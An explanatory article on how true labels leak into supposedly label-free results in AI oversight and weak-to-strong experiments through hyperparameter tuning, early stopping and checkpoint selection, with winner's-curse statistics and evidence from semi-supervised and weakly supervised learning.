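# Hidden supervision through model selection in AI oversight experiments

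## What is hidden supervision, and why does it matter in oversight experiments?

Hidden supervision occurs when the correct answers to a task (called *true labels* or ground truth) influence a training method's result, even though the method's description leaves them out. The problem arises in research on AI oversight, which tests whether people can train or steer an AI system on tasks they cannot grade themselves. Even if a method never trains on true labels, they can raise its score when researchers use them to choose a setting, a stopping point or a version of the model to report.

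Suppose a team wants to make a language model better at mathematics without giving it any answers. *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (2025) describes an existing method, test-time reinforcement learning. The model writes many solutions to the same question, and a program takes the most common final answer as a provisional label. Each solution earns a reward of 1 if it ends in that answer and 0 otherwise, and training shifts the model towards the rewarded solutions. None of these steps uses an answer key. The team saves a copy of the model at twenty points during training. It then scores all twenty copies on 500 questions for which it has the key, finds scores between 58% and 70%, and publishes the 70% as the result of "unsupervised" training. A team without the key could not have known which copy to keep, and might well have kept the last one, which scored 64%.

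### Why researchers withhold answers that they have

Developers mostly steer today's models with human judgement. Raters score a model's outputs, and training reinforces whatever scored well. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no rater could reliably check for safety or for faithfulness to the request. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success and on which people make systematic errors of judgement. One such task is deciding what a batch of safety tests implies about a model's behaviour after release. Collecting more human ratings does not help with tasks like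 these, because approval is no longer a sign of correctness. Bowkis and colleagues see two leading candidates for a solution. Developers can train on tasks that people can check and rely on the result carrying over to harder ones, or they can improve the judgement itself, for instance by splitting a task into parts that people can check.

To test whether an oversight method works, an experimenter needs a task with known answers. The experimenter withholds the true labels from training, to simulate a task where nobody has them, and uses them at the end to measure success. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that true labels would not exist for tasks beyond human evaluation. They write that they allowed themselves access for scientific purposes and checked results against the labels many times while developing their methods. They also kept their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of their language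 tasks out of that development. Experiments need these measurements to produce a result, but a problem arises when experimenters also use them to make later choices.

Four kinds of experiment follow this pattern. In *weak-to-strong training*, researchers train a strong pretrained model (one that has already learned from a large body of text) on the answers of a weaker model. The weaker model stands in for a fallible human supervisor, and the researchers see how far the strong model surpasses it.

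*Unsupervised elicitation* tries to get correct answers from a pretrained model using only unlabelled questions, without an outside supervisor. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) do this by searching for a set of true/false labels that do not contradict each other and that the model can predict from one another.

*Easy-to-hard generalization* uses true labels only for easy examples and measures performance on hard ones. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with unsupervised elicitation on the same tasks.

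The remaining kind gives a judge, either a person or a weaker model, help in deciding which answer is right. The help may be a conversation with an AI assistant or a debate between two AI systems. For example, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate.

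In all four, the score is used to predict how well the method would do where no labels exist. An overestimate is hard to correct later. Canavan and colleagues warn of "silent" failures, in which nobody can check the answers and an inadequate method may show no sign of trouble until it fails catastrophically.

### Terms and a formula

Machine learning researchers divide their examples into sets according to how they use them. The algorithm adjusts the model using the *training set*. Researchers keep the *validation set* out of training and use it to make choices. They use the *test set* only to measure the final result. If they use a test set to make a choice, it becomes a validation set, even if they still call it a test set.

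A *hyperparameter* is a setting that the researcher fixes outside the training process, such as the size of each adjustment or the number of passes through the data. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model saved during training. *Early stopping* means ending training, or going back to an earlier checkpoint, when a chosen measure stops improving. *Model selection* is any choice of one candidate from several, which may differ in settings, checkpoints, random seeds, layers or prompts. *Oracle selection* means picking the candidate that scores best against the true labels of the target task.

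The clearest early statement of the problem comes from domain generalization, a neighbouring field where researchers might train an image classifier on photographs and cartoons and test it on sketches. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) argue that choosing hyperparameters is itself a learning problem, at least as hard as fitting the model, and that an algorithm without a rule for choosing them is "incomplete". They report results for models selected using target labels, but label these "oracle" results and do not accept them as a valid benchmark. They also limit each algorithm to 20 queries of the target labels, one per combination of hyperparameters, and do not allow early stopping. Without some limit, they point out, a researcher could train on the target examples. Selection and training both move information from the labels into the finished model,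 though selection moves less.

Weak-to-strong experiments usually express their results as *performance gap recovered* (PGR), which Burns and colleagues define from three scores:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the accuracy of the weak supervisor, "student" is the accuracy of the strong model trained on the supervisor's labels, and "ceiling" is the accuracy of the same strong model trained on true labels. If these are 60%, 75% and 90%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so PGR is 0.5. PGR is 0 when the student only matches its supervisor and 1 when it matches the ceiling.

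Now suppose the 75% came from the final checkpoint, and the researchers used true labels to find an earlier checkpoint that reaches 78%. Using the earlier checkpoint raises PGR from 0.5 to 0.6. Three points of accuracy add ten points of PGR because the gap is only 30 points wide. With a gap of 10 points, they would add 30. Readers of a PGR figure therefore need to know which checkpoint supplied the middle number.

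### Four routes for the labels

True labels get into a nominally label-free result by way of tuning, stopping, picking and prompt revision.

Tuning means trying several hyperparameter values and keeping the one that scores best on labelled examples of the target task, which lets those labels influence the result. Burns and colleagues limited this influence by tuning only on smaller models and on 8 of their 22 language datasets. Sometimes hyperparameters can be chosen without labelled examples at all. The algorithm of Wen and colleagues has a coefficient that weighs the mutual predictability of the labels against contradictions among them. They start it at 50 and may lower it to 20 or 30 depending on how fast the search runs, "without reference to any validation data". *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) offers another label-free rule, for a case with no suitable validation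 data. The rule selects the settings under which a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, varies most in confidence across easy examples.

The choice of when to stop training matters most when the training labels are faulty, because a model may improve at first and then begin to copy the faults. In their main language experiments, Burns and colleagues chose when to stop by measuring accuracy against held-out *weak* labels. They also tried using the true labels to choose, which added 10 percentage points of PGR. They called this "cheating" and did not consider it a valid method.

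Picking happens after the candidates exist, as with the twenty checkpoints, and is ordinary practice in much of machine learning. According to *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers normally choose a checkpoint by its training or validation performance, or by searching through every saved copy. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports that most studies of learning from faulty labels give either the best test accuracy reached at any time or the average over the last few rounds of training, and objects that both require the test set. The objection seems right about the best accuracy but too strong about the average, because averaging the last few rounds is a fixed rule that uses the test labels only to measure the result, not to select it.

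Even a small choice made using labels can greatly change a method's measured accuracy. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), an older elicitation method, trains a probe to give confident and opposite answers to a statement and its contradiction, but the training doesn't determine which answer means "true". When Wen and colleagues ran CCS for comparison, they reported its best accuracy over all layers of the model and both directions of the probe, which was 67% on a set of mathematics problems. The choice of direction is a single bit of information, but reading the same probe in the opposite direction would have given about 33%. Here, using labels raised the rival method's score, which made the comparison harder for Wen and colleagues' own algorithm.

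Prompt revision is the least visible route to hidden supervision, because it involves no formal search and often leaves no record of the attempts. A researcher writes an instruction, looks at which labelled questions the model got wrong, and rewrites the instruction. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) discuss the equivalent practice with images in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*. They write that choosing settings by looking over the target data is still leakage, "just in a less automated way", and that so is choosing them from other people's published scores.

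Using even a few labels to choose among models can substantially improve the choice. *AgentSSL* (2026), a study of AI agents that build models from mostly unlabelled data, compared ways of choosing among the finished candidates. Methods that used 25 labels or fewer came much closer to the best available candidate than scores computed without labels did. If an experiment that relied on such labels is described as using "no labels", someone who tries to repeat it without them may get a considerably worse result.

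### Contamination, luck and other human influence

Hidden supervision is easy to confuse with *pretraining contamination*, in which a model's pretraining text already contained the test questions or close relatives of them. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that their models were pretrained on questions similar to those in SciQ, a collection of simple science questions. Both problems make a method look better than it would on a new task, but contamination is present before the experiment begins and affects every candidate built from the model, whereas hidden supervision comes from what the researchers do afterwards. They therefore need different remedies. Writing new test questions deals with contamination, but researchers can still introduce hidden supervision by scoring twenty checkpoints on those questions and keeping the best. Selecting a checkpoint without using labels avoids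 this, but the model may still have memorised the answers.

Hidden supervision is also easy to confuse with luck. Twenty equally good checkpoints will get different scores on 500 questions, and the highest score will overstate the quality of the checkpoint that got it. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, in models trained on mathematics, measuring the chosen checkpoint on the same items used to select it can exaggerate the gain. The paper recommends freezing the choice and then measuring on independent examples. This corrects for luck but doesn't remove hidden supervision, which is easy to miss because a clean test set looks like a complete defence. Suppose the team from the opening case tests its 70% checkpoint on 500 new questions, where it scores 68%, while the last checkpoint stays at 64%. Two points of the original six-point gain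 were luck. The other four reflect a better checkpoint, which the team needed true labels to find.

Supervision can also be hidden in a much wider sense. Lao (2026), in *Position*, argues that in computer vision the absence of labels has never meant the absence of human supervision. Photographers centre their subjects, dataset builders decide which images to keep, and designers decide that a mirrored picture shows the same thing. Lao considers the objection that every system involves human choices, so the distinction between supervised and unsupervised is merely verbal, and replies that unavoidable assumptions are all the more worth stating. A narrower reply for oversight experiments is that people facing a task nobody can mark will still be able to collect data and design training objectives, but they won't have the answers.

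### Could the same choice have been made if nobody had the answers?

Asking this question about each choice in an experiment separates hidden supervision from ordinary research decisions. The question follows from the purpose of oversight experiments. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments in which non-experts work with a model and experts only grade the outcome. The paper's stated aim is for the non-experts eventually to succeed "on the first attempt", with no feedback from the grading.

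Training for a number of steps fixed in advance passes the test. So does using weak labels to decide when to stop, since the weak supervisor would still be available. Using true labels on easy examples passes in easy-to-hard experiments, which assume that people can label the easy cases. Keeping the best of twenty checkpoints by their true scores fails even when the researchers honestly report it, because the selection still depends on true labels.

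Some choices are acceptable in one experiment but not in another. Canavan and colleagues took their probes' activations from whichever layer gave CCS its best performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This choice relied on answers to nearly the same task when they tested the probes on altered versions of those problems, but when they tested them on spotting malicious computer commands, it relied on answers to a different task, which people might well have. This kind of help does little to weaken their main finding that no method worked reliably, since the methods fell short even with it.

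A researcher may refine a technique on tasks with known answers, freeze every setting, and apply it to a task without them. This remains possible in the situation the experiments are meant to imitate, provided the settings carry over. One way to check whether they do is to hold out a model and half the tasks, as Burns and colleagues did, but the check becomes less reliable with repeated use. Mucsányi and colleagues call this an unavoidable dilemma, because nobody can show that a method works on unseen data without looking at the data, after which it is no longer unseen. Their rule of thumb is to use a test set once per paper. Comparing methods across papers on a shared benchmark also makes the benchmark less reliable, though they regard this as much less severe than one team reusing the same test set repeatedly.

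## How much can choosing among finished models add?

Choosing among finished models is a simple learning algorithm. It scores K candidates on n labelled examples and returns the one with the highest score. The selected model therefore depends on the labels, and on average it is better than one picked at random. Researchers tend not to think of this as training because the candidates themselves don't change.

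Selection has two effects, and both occurred in the earlier example of the twenty checkpoints. Two points of the winner's six-point lead were *score inflation*, the excess of its measured score over its true accuracy. The other four were a real gain, which remains on a fresh test set and is the hidden supervision.

### Splitting the winner's lead

A simple model shows how large each effect is. Suppose the candidates' true accuracies, meaning their accuracies over an endless supply of questions from the task, have a standard deviation of t. Scoring a candidate on only n questions adds an error with a standard deviation of s = √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the candidate's true accuracy. Assume for now that the true accuracies and the errors follow bell curves and are all independent.

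The measured scores then have a variance of t² + s². Let E(K) be the average value of the largest of K random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. E(K) is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten, 1.87 for twenty and 2.51 for a hundred. The winner's measured score is therefore E(K)√(t² + s²) above the mean of the pool on average.

Only part of that lead is real. True differences between candidates account for a fraction t²/(t² + s²) of the variance in measured scores, and with bell curves the same fraction of any candidate's measured lead is, on average, real. Multiplying the lead by this fraction gives the real gain, and the remainder is inflation:

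Real gain = E(K) · t² / √(t² + s²)

Inflation = E(K) · s² / √(t² + s²)

The result is old. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) derives a version that allows for correlated errors. It traces the result to the breeder's equation, which predicts how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will keep, and to the "optimizer's curse" from decision analysis.

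If 20 checkpoints with an average accuracy of 70% and a spread of t = 3 points are scored on 200 labelled questions, the noise s is about 3.2 points. On average, the top-scoring checkpoint gets 78.2% on those questions but has a true accuracy of 73.8%, so selection adds 3.8 points of real accuracy and inflates the score by another 4.4. In a weak-to-strong experiment with a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling at 90%, a checkpoint picked at random has an average PGR of 0.33. The selected checkpoint has an average PGR of 0.61 on the 200 questions and 0.46 on fresh ones. The fresh-question figure is still 0.13 higher than for a random pick because the true labels were used to choose the checkpoint.

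The balance between the two effects depends heavily on the number of labelled questions. With the same 20 checkpoints:

| Labelled questions | Noise (s), points | Real gain, points | Inflation, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.2 | 1.7 | 16.3 |
| 200 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 | 5.3 | 0.6 |

Using a larger validation set, the usual advice to researchers worried about selection, reduces the inflation but increases the hidden supervision, because better measurements lead to better choices of model. With unlimited questions, the real gain would level off at E(K)·t, or 5.6 points here. Adding candidates increases the gain more slowly; with 200 questions, going from 20 candidates to 100 raises it from 3.8 points to 5.1. The spread among checkpoints matters most. If they differ by 1 point instead of 3, the real gain drops to about half a point, and nearly all of the winner's lead is luck.

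Statistical corrections can replace a fresh test set for estimating how well the selected model performs. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) gives a correction that produces valid estimates of that model's true performance, whatever the dependence between candidates. This corrects the performance the team reports, but the team still has the same model, chosen with the same labels.

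The formula compares the winner with a model picked at random, but the fair comparison is with the model the team would have chosen without labels. Such a team might simply keep the last checkpoint. If accuracy tends to rise throughout training, the last checkpoint beats a random pick, and the labels add less than the formula estimates. If the model deteriorates so much late in training that the last checkpoint is worse than a random pick, the labels add more.

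A team can estimate t from its own results by subtracting s² from the variance of the measured scores. Hu and Tang tested this kind of reasoning on real candidates. They had language models rewrite their own instructions for a task, four rewrites at a time, and scored each rewrite on 600 questions. They then repeatedly split off a small part of the 600, picked the best rewrite on that part, and measured how much of its lead over the other rewrites survived on the rest. With 16 questions for selection, between 1% and 51% of the lead survived, depending on the model and task. Across nine settings, the bell-curve formula's prediction of the surviving fraction was off by 0.064 on average. The formula overestimated the fraction when a few rewrites were catastrophically bad, presumably because such outliers widen the spread without making the good candidates easier to rank.

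### Candidates that resemble one another

Real candidates are rarely independent. Twenty checkpoints from one training run will agree on most questions, which affects their quality and their luck differently.

Selection can only exploit differences in quality between the candidates, so only the unshared part of t counts. If the whole run went well and all twenty checkpoints are similarly good, picking the best adds little. Likewise, only the unshared part of s counts, because an easy set of 200 questions raises every checkpoint's score by a similar amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. If half of the variance in both quality and error is shared, the real gain in the example falls from 3.8 points to 2.7, and the inflation from 4.4 to 3.1. Similar quality reduces hidden supervision, but similar errors can increase it. If half of the error variance is shared but none of the quality variance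 is, the real gain rises to 4.5 points, because luck then accounts for less of the difference between the candidates' scores.

*Winning by Peeking* (2026) studied software that searches for models automatically. For each of 58 datasets, it compared the best test score among the first K candidates with the test score of the candidate that would have been chosen using a separate validation set. The difference averaged 0.11 points of accuracy for 2 candidates and only 0.27 for 80. A standard upper limit on inflation, s√(2 ln K), would have allowed 1.30 points for 80. The paper attributes this gap to the error that candidates share when they are scored on the same rows, though part of it arises because the limit is loose (for 80 candidates, √(2 ln K) is about 3.0, whereas E(K) is about 2.4).

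Those small numbers don't show that hidden supervision is negligible. The comparison candidate had also been selected using true labels, so most of the real gain was already in the baseline and cancelled out. A study can therefore find almost no inflation even when a good deal of a procedure's performance comes from its labels.

### Few bits, many points

A choice among K candidate models has K possible outcomes, so it can carry at most log₂ K bits of information about the labels. For 20 candidates, that is 4.3 bits. Two hundred yes/no labels can hold 200 bits, and a model trained on them could in principle learn all of them. By this measure, choosing a checkpoint uses at most about 2% of the information in the labels.

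But a few bits can add many points of accuracy, because they only have to pick out a better model that already exists, not describe one. If a pool holds one model that is right 90% of the time and another that is right 50% of the time, a single bit is enough to pick the better one, which adds 20 points over the 70% expected from choosing at random. Choosing which way round to read a probe, as in the CCS comparison described earlier, is a similar case. The gain depends on how much the candidates differ, which can't be inferred from the number of bits.

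In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) replaced training entirely with selection. They made 5,000 copies of a pretrained language model, added random noise to each copy's weights, and scored every copy on 200 labelled examples. They kept the best 50 and had them vote on new questions. They used the labels only to rank the copies, never to correct a model's mistakes. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 79.8% to 87.1%. Two standard reinforcement learning methods with the same training compute reached about 83%, though they gave one answer per question and would have gained from voting too. Gan and Isola measured accuracy on separate test questions, so selecting on the 200 examples did not inflate these results. Picking one copy out of 5,000 conveys at most 12.3 bits of information, and this alone improved substantially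 on the original model. Picking a set of 50 can convey about 400 bits.

The labels account for at most part of the improvement. When Gan and Isola broke down the gains on GSM8K under a strict answer checker, about three fifths came merely from putting answers in the required format. Voting also helps by itself. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the gains and then tested the parts of the method separately. With one fairly strong model, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems was 63.3% for a single answer and 80.7% for the full method. Sampling many answers from the unaltered model and taking the most common one, with no labelled selection, reached 77.7%. The random noise and the labelled ranking together therefore added only about 3 of the 17 points.

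Labels mattered more with weaker models, since voting doesn't help when most of the answers are wrong. Dufour and colleagues fixed their voting baseline's temperature, which controls how varied the sampled answers are, at 0.7 in advance. Choosing this one setting by test score instead would have added at most 4.0 points for the strong model, but up to 16.9 for weaker ones. Some of that gain would be inflation, but a reader who saw only the higher score, described as the accuracy of a voting method that uses no labels, would still be badly misled about what the method can do without them.

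### Repeated rounds on the same labels

Experimenters usually make several choices in turn, such as a learning rate, a stopping point and a prompt, often using the same labelled questions. Each choice among 20 candidates raises the upper limit on the information selection can take from the labels by about 4.3 bits. After 47 such choices the limit is 203 bits, more than the 200 bits that 200 yes/no labels can hold. The limit then no longer rules out the possibility that the finished method has absorbed every label, though in practice many of the choices will change little.

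The cap rises because each round builds on the last. Forty-seven rounds of 20 make 940 candidates. If a team built all 940 in advance and picked the best, its choice could carry only 9.9 bits. When the winner of each round determines the candidates for the next, the process can end in 20⁴⁷ different places, depending on the labels. The limit on inflation rises for the same reason. With 200 questions and 3.2 points of noise, the limit s√(2 ln K) is about 12 points for one choice among 940. For the 47 rounds it is more than 50 points, which doesn't constrain a model at 70% because its score can rise by only 30.

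Statisticians call this *adaptive reuse*. A held-out set loses its validity as researchers base successive decisions on it. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, credits Dwork and colleagues with formalising this problem in 2015. In the same work, they proposed protected holdouts, which limit what each query can reveal.

In Hu and Tang's main experiment, a model rewrote its own instruction for up to 20 rounds and kept a rewrite whenever it scored higher than the current instruction on a fixed set of questions. The final score on that set exceeded the accuracy on held-out questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Some of the improvement was real. On a task of sorting questions by the type of answer required, the smaller of two models gained 13.7 points on held-out questions when it selected on 16 questions and 24.2 points when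 it selected on 256. The larger set therefore brought less inflation and more real gain, as in the table above. On GSM8K, however, no version of the procedure gained more than 3.1 points, whatever the number of questions. Selection also doesn't account for all of the 24.2 points, because the first rewrite of a crude one-sentence instruction was usually an improvement anyway.

Inflation doesn't simply add up from round to round. Hu and Tang suggest this is because, once an instruction with a lucky score is in place, any rewrite has to beat that inflated score. They call this possible effect "lock-in". It would slow the growth of inflation, but it might also block real improvements. Their data are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

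### Over-fitting in model selection

In the simple model, adding candidates never makes the winner worse, because each new candidate is on average as good as the others. That guarantee can fail in real searches, as Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, the classic account of what selection does in ordinary supervised learning.

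In one experiment, researchers generated 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples each and trained a classifier on every one. They tuned the classifier's hyperparameters step by step to reduce its cross-validation error, measured by repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest. On average, this error fell throughout the tuning. The true error, which they could calculate because they had generated the data, fell for the first 30 or 40 steps and then began to rise. The later steps were fitting the hyperparameters to chance features of each dataset's 64 examples.

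Tuning more settings makes it easier to fit chance patterns in the data used for tuning. Cawley and Talbot compared two versions of the classifier on 13 benchmarks. One had a single scale for all the input measurements, while the other had a separate scale for each. The second version includes the first as a special case, so with perfect tuning it could never be worse. In practice it was significantly better on only one benchmark and significantly worse on most. When predicting heart disease, it had an error rate of 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simpler version, even though it scored better during tuning. In an oversight experiment, a team that tunes many settings against very few true labels may therefore end up with a worse model than a team that keeps the defaults.

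Cawley and Talbot recommend judging a selection score by its variance at least as much as by its bias. A score that is wrong by the same amount for every candidate still ranks them correctly, but one that is right on average and varies widely from sample to sample will often rank a poor candidate first.

The second half of their paper covers how researchers report results. Some studies chose hyperparameters once, using all the data, and then split the data into training and test sets. This made the classifier look better on all 13 benchmarks than it did when the choice was repeated within each split. The apparent gain was as much as 1.2 percentage points, with only two hyperparameters to set, and was often as large as the differences between competing algorithms.

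Another common practice was to choose hyperparameters on the first five of a benchmark's training sets and apply the median values to all of them. This too lowered the reported error rates. Some of the examples used for tuning could have turned up later as test examples, so Cawley and Talbot tested the practice on artificial data, where they could keep every training and test example separate. The advantage remained, because the median of five choices was better than a choice based on a single training set. This is real gain in the sense used here: the models were better on clean test data, but someone with only one training set could not have obtained them.

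Their remedy is to treat selection as part of fitting the model, repeat it from scratch for every new sample of data, and compare whole procedures, each made up of a learning algorithm and its selection rule. In ordinary machine learning this is enough, because users will have labels for both steps. In an oversight experiment, if the selection uses true labels, then the method as a whole uses them too, and repeating the selection properly gives an accurate score for a supervised method.

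### Leakage across 2,047 datasets

Roth made the broadest measurements of selection effects, using controlled comparisons on 2,047 datasets. Each dataset is a table whose rows must be sorted into two classes, and the median table has about 1,900 rows. For each kind of leakage, Roth ran a clean procedure and a leaky one on the same data and compared their AUC. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

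Using the test data to decide when to stop training raised AUC by 0.008 on average. Screening algorithms on the test data raised it by 0.013, whether 1, 5 or 11 were screened. Choosing the best of ten configurations by test score, rather than one at random, raised it by 0.040, with an increase on 92% of the datasets.

Roth attributes the constant 0.013 to correlation. The algorithms all find the same signal in the same data, so extra candidates hardly raise the maximum. This plausibly explains why the figure doesn't grow between 1 and 11 algorithms, but not why it is already 0.013 with one, when there is nothing to choose between. Roth argues that a single evaluation on the test data already counts as selection. A simpler reading is that the leaky and clean procedures differed in some other way. Similarly, in the experiment with configurations, the leaky procedure scored 0.021 *lower* when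 there was only one configuration. Offsets of this size make the smaller effects hard to interpret.

These figures mainly measure inflation, meaning how far a leaky score exceeds the score from an honest procedure. The figures for early stopping and screening do not separate luck from better models, but Roth does try to separate them for the choice among configurations. Changing only the random seed should produce equally good models, so any benefit from picking the best of ten seeds should be luck. Subtracting that benefit suggests that about 90% of the effect was luck at typical dataset sizes. At 100,000 rows luck had almost vanished, yet the best of ten configurations still led by 0.035, nearly all of it real. The 90% figure is shaky because Roth's two experiments with ten seeds gave quite different benefits. The benefit was 0.045 in one, and in the other it was 0.016 for random forests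 and zero for logistic regression. The result for large datasets depends much less on the estimated benefit from picking seeds. Roth attributes the remaining 0.035 to genuine differences between algorithms, which "is what model selection is for", and so does not count it as leakage, but it would be the part to worry about in an experiment meant to do without true labels.

Even the real part of Roth's figures is a poor guide to the size of the gain in an oversight experiment. Roth's models learned from correct labels, and with correct labels it makes little difference whether training stops somewhat early or late. A strong model that learns from a weak supervisor's mistakes may get better and then worse, which makes its checkpoints differ more in performance. The real gain grows with that difference, so an average of 0.008 AUC for early stopping on ordinary tables is no reason to expect a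 small gain in an oversight experiment.

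## What happened in semi-supervised and weakly supervised learning when validation labels became scarce?

Two branches of machine learning ran into hidden supervision well before oversight research did, because true labels are expensive and both branches try to use few of them. In *semi-supervised learning*, researchers have a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. One common technique, pseudo-labelling, trains a model on its own confident predictions for the unlabelled examples. Another, consistency regularization, trains it to give the same answer for slightly altered copies of an image. In *weakly supervised learning*, researchers have labels for many examples, but the labels come from imperfect sources such as hand-written rules. A rule might mark every film review containing "awful" as negative. Yet many published experiments in both fields used thousands of true labels to tune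 the methods.

### More labels for tuning than for training

*Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) gave the first full account of the problem. Researchers usually built a semi-supervised benchmark by discarding most of the training labels from a fully labelled dataset, but they left the validation set intact. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, many papers kept 1,000 training labels and about 7,000 validation labels, so a result described as using 1,000 labels drew on about 8,000. Oliver and colleagues point out that anyone who really had the other 7,000 labels would use them for training.

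They then asked how many validation examples a researcher needs to measure an error rate to within one percentage point. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of n independent results misses its true value by p or more:

P(|measured error − true error| ≥ p) ≤ 2 exp(−2np²)

For 95% confidence, setting p to 0.01 and the right-hand side to 0.05 gives n = ln(40) / (2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400. Oliver and colleagues round this to "nearly 20,000". The semi-supervised methods they compared often differed by one percentage point or less, and the training sets had only 1,000 or 4,000 labels.

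The figure is a worst case, because the inequality holds for any error rate and measurements are less noisy when errors are rare. By the noise formula from the previous section, measuring a model's error rate to the same precision takes about 4,300 examples if it errs 13% of the time and about 2,200 if it errs 6% of the time. The better methods reached roughly these error rates on the two main benchmarks, so even by this formula, validation would require more labels than there were for training.

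A researcher can choose between two models without knowing either error rate exactly. If both models fail on the same difficult images, the difference between their scores is more reliable than either score. Oliver and colleagues tested whether this makes small validation sets sufficient. They trained models on SVHN with four semi-supervised methods and 1,000 labels, then scored them on validation sets of several sizes, using ten random sets of each size. They could tell some of the methods apart with 1,000 validation examples, but not with 100, which they considered realistic for a training set of 1,000, even when they compared the models on the same images. This is about what one would expect, because the four methods' true error rates lay between roughly 5.6% and 7.6%, and the noise in a score from 100 examples is about 2.4 percentage points.

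The new comparison also gave ordinary supervised training, with no unlabelled data, as many tuning trials as each semi-supervised method. An earlier paper had reported that a consistency method cut the error rate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, from 34.9% to 12.4%. In the new comparison, the same method cut it from 20.3% to 16.4%. The two studies used different networks, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the improvement reported earlier was evidently due to a poor baseline. However, most of the new results still relied on the large standard validation sets.

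### Tuning with a few hundred labels

The practice was still common five years later. In one widely used benchmark, researchers trained on 80 or 400 labelled images of kidney tissue and tuned on 23,640. *Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning for medical image classification* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports this example and disputes the 2018 paper's warning that extensive tuning on small validation sets "may be somewhat futile".

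Huang and colleagues tested 16 methods on up to four medical datasets. The validation sets had 235 to 600 images and were never larger than the training sets. Three methods used only labelled images, while the other 13 also learned from unlabelled ones. For each dataset, every method had the same amount of time on one graphics processor, between 25 and 100 hours, to try random settings one after another. They kept the checkpoint with the best validation score and repeated the whole search five times.

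Test accuracy rose during the search for every method, but some of the rise came from ordinary training, since each search began with an untrained model. In a more informative experiment, Huang and colleagues compared tuning with borrowing settings that had worked on another dataset, either CIFAR-10 or the kidney images. For each set of borrowed settings, they moved the validation images into the training set and trained once. Tuning gave the best of the three results in 22 of the 33 combinations of method and dataset that they tested.

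Settings borrowed from another dataset could give much lower or much higher accuracy than tuning. On retinal photographs, a method called MixMatch reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies within each class) of 77.1% after tuning but 61.8% with the settings from the kidney images, and its training broke down with the CIFAR-10 settings. On the same photographs, FlexMatch reached 74.5% with borrowed settings and 67.2% after tuning. Part of tuning's advantage came from choosing when to stop training. Without a validation set there was no good way to pick a checkpoint, and Huang and colleagues saw neighbouring checkpoints with similar training losses differ by more than 5 points in test accuracy.

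The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Oliver and colleagues were concerned with validation sets a tenth the size of the training set, while Huang and colleagues allowed one as large as the training set. Oliver and colleagues could also distinguish some methods at that larger size. The tasks differ too. Tuning a single method mostly means avoiding very bad settings, which a few hundred labels can identify because they may be tens of points worse than good ones. Ranking finished methods that are a point or two apart takes far more labels.

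A few hundred true labels used only for selection can evidently improve a result by many points. This is useful for a hospital with 800 labelled images, but it is a reason for caution when an experimenter describes a method as label-free.

### True labels behind the weak ones

Weakly supervised training sets often contain no true labels, unlike semi-supervised ones, so any true labels in the validation set matter more. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, re-examined five weakly supervised methods on eight English datasets, with tasks such as sorting news stories by topic and finding names in text. The simplest method fine-tunes a pretrained language model on the weak labels. The others are designed to limit the damage from wrong labels, for instance by correcting them or giving some examples less weight. The developers of these methods had relied on true validation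 labels for early stopping and other purposes, although the methods appeared to need only weak labels for training. The standard validation sets for these tasks contain between 178 and 12,000 examples.

Zhu and colleagues selected models with true validation labels, with weak labels for the same validation examples, or with no validation labels, in which case they drew the settings at random. They then checked whether the trained models were more accurate than the rules that had produced the weak labels, since otherwise there is little reason to train a model. With true validation labels, every method beat the rules. With weak labels, the methods barely improved on the rules and did no better than with random settings. Two of the five methods could not run without validation labels, because they use them, true or weak, during training.

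Early in training on weak labels, a well-pretrained model agrees with the true labels more often than with the weak ones. Later it begins to reproduce the mistakes of the rules that produced the weak labels. Zhu and colleagues found that models pretrained on far less text picked up these mistakes sooner. A good checkpoint therefore exists partway through training, but a validation set labelled by the same rules presumably gives higher scores to models that copy the mistakes, and so points to the wrong checkpoint. This would partly explain why stopping by weak labels gave no benefit in these experiments.

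In most cases, five validation examples per class with true labels were enough for the methods to outperform the rules. The benefit levelled off at around 30 examples per class, or around 200 sentences in the tasks that involved finding names.

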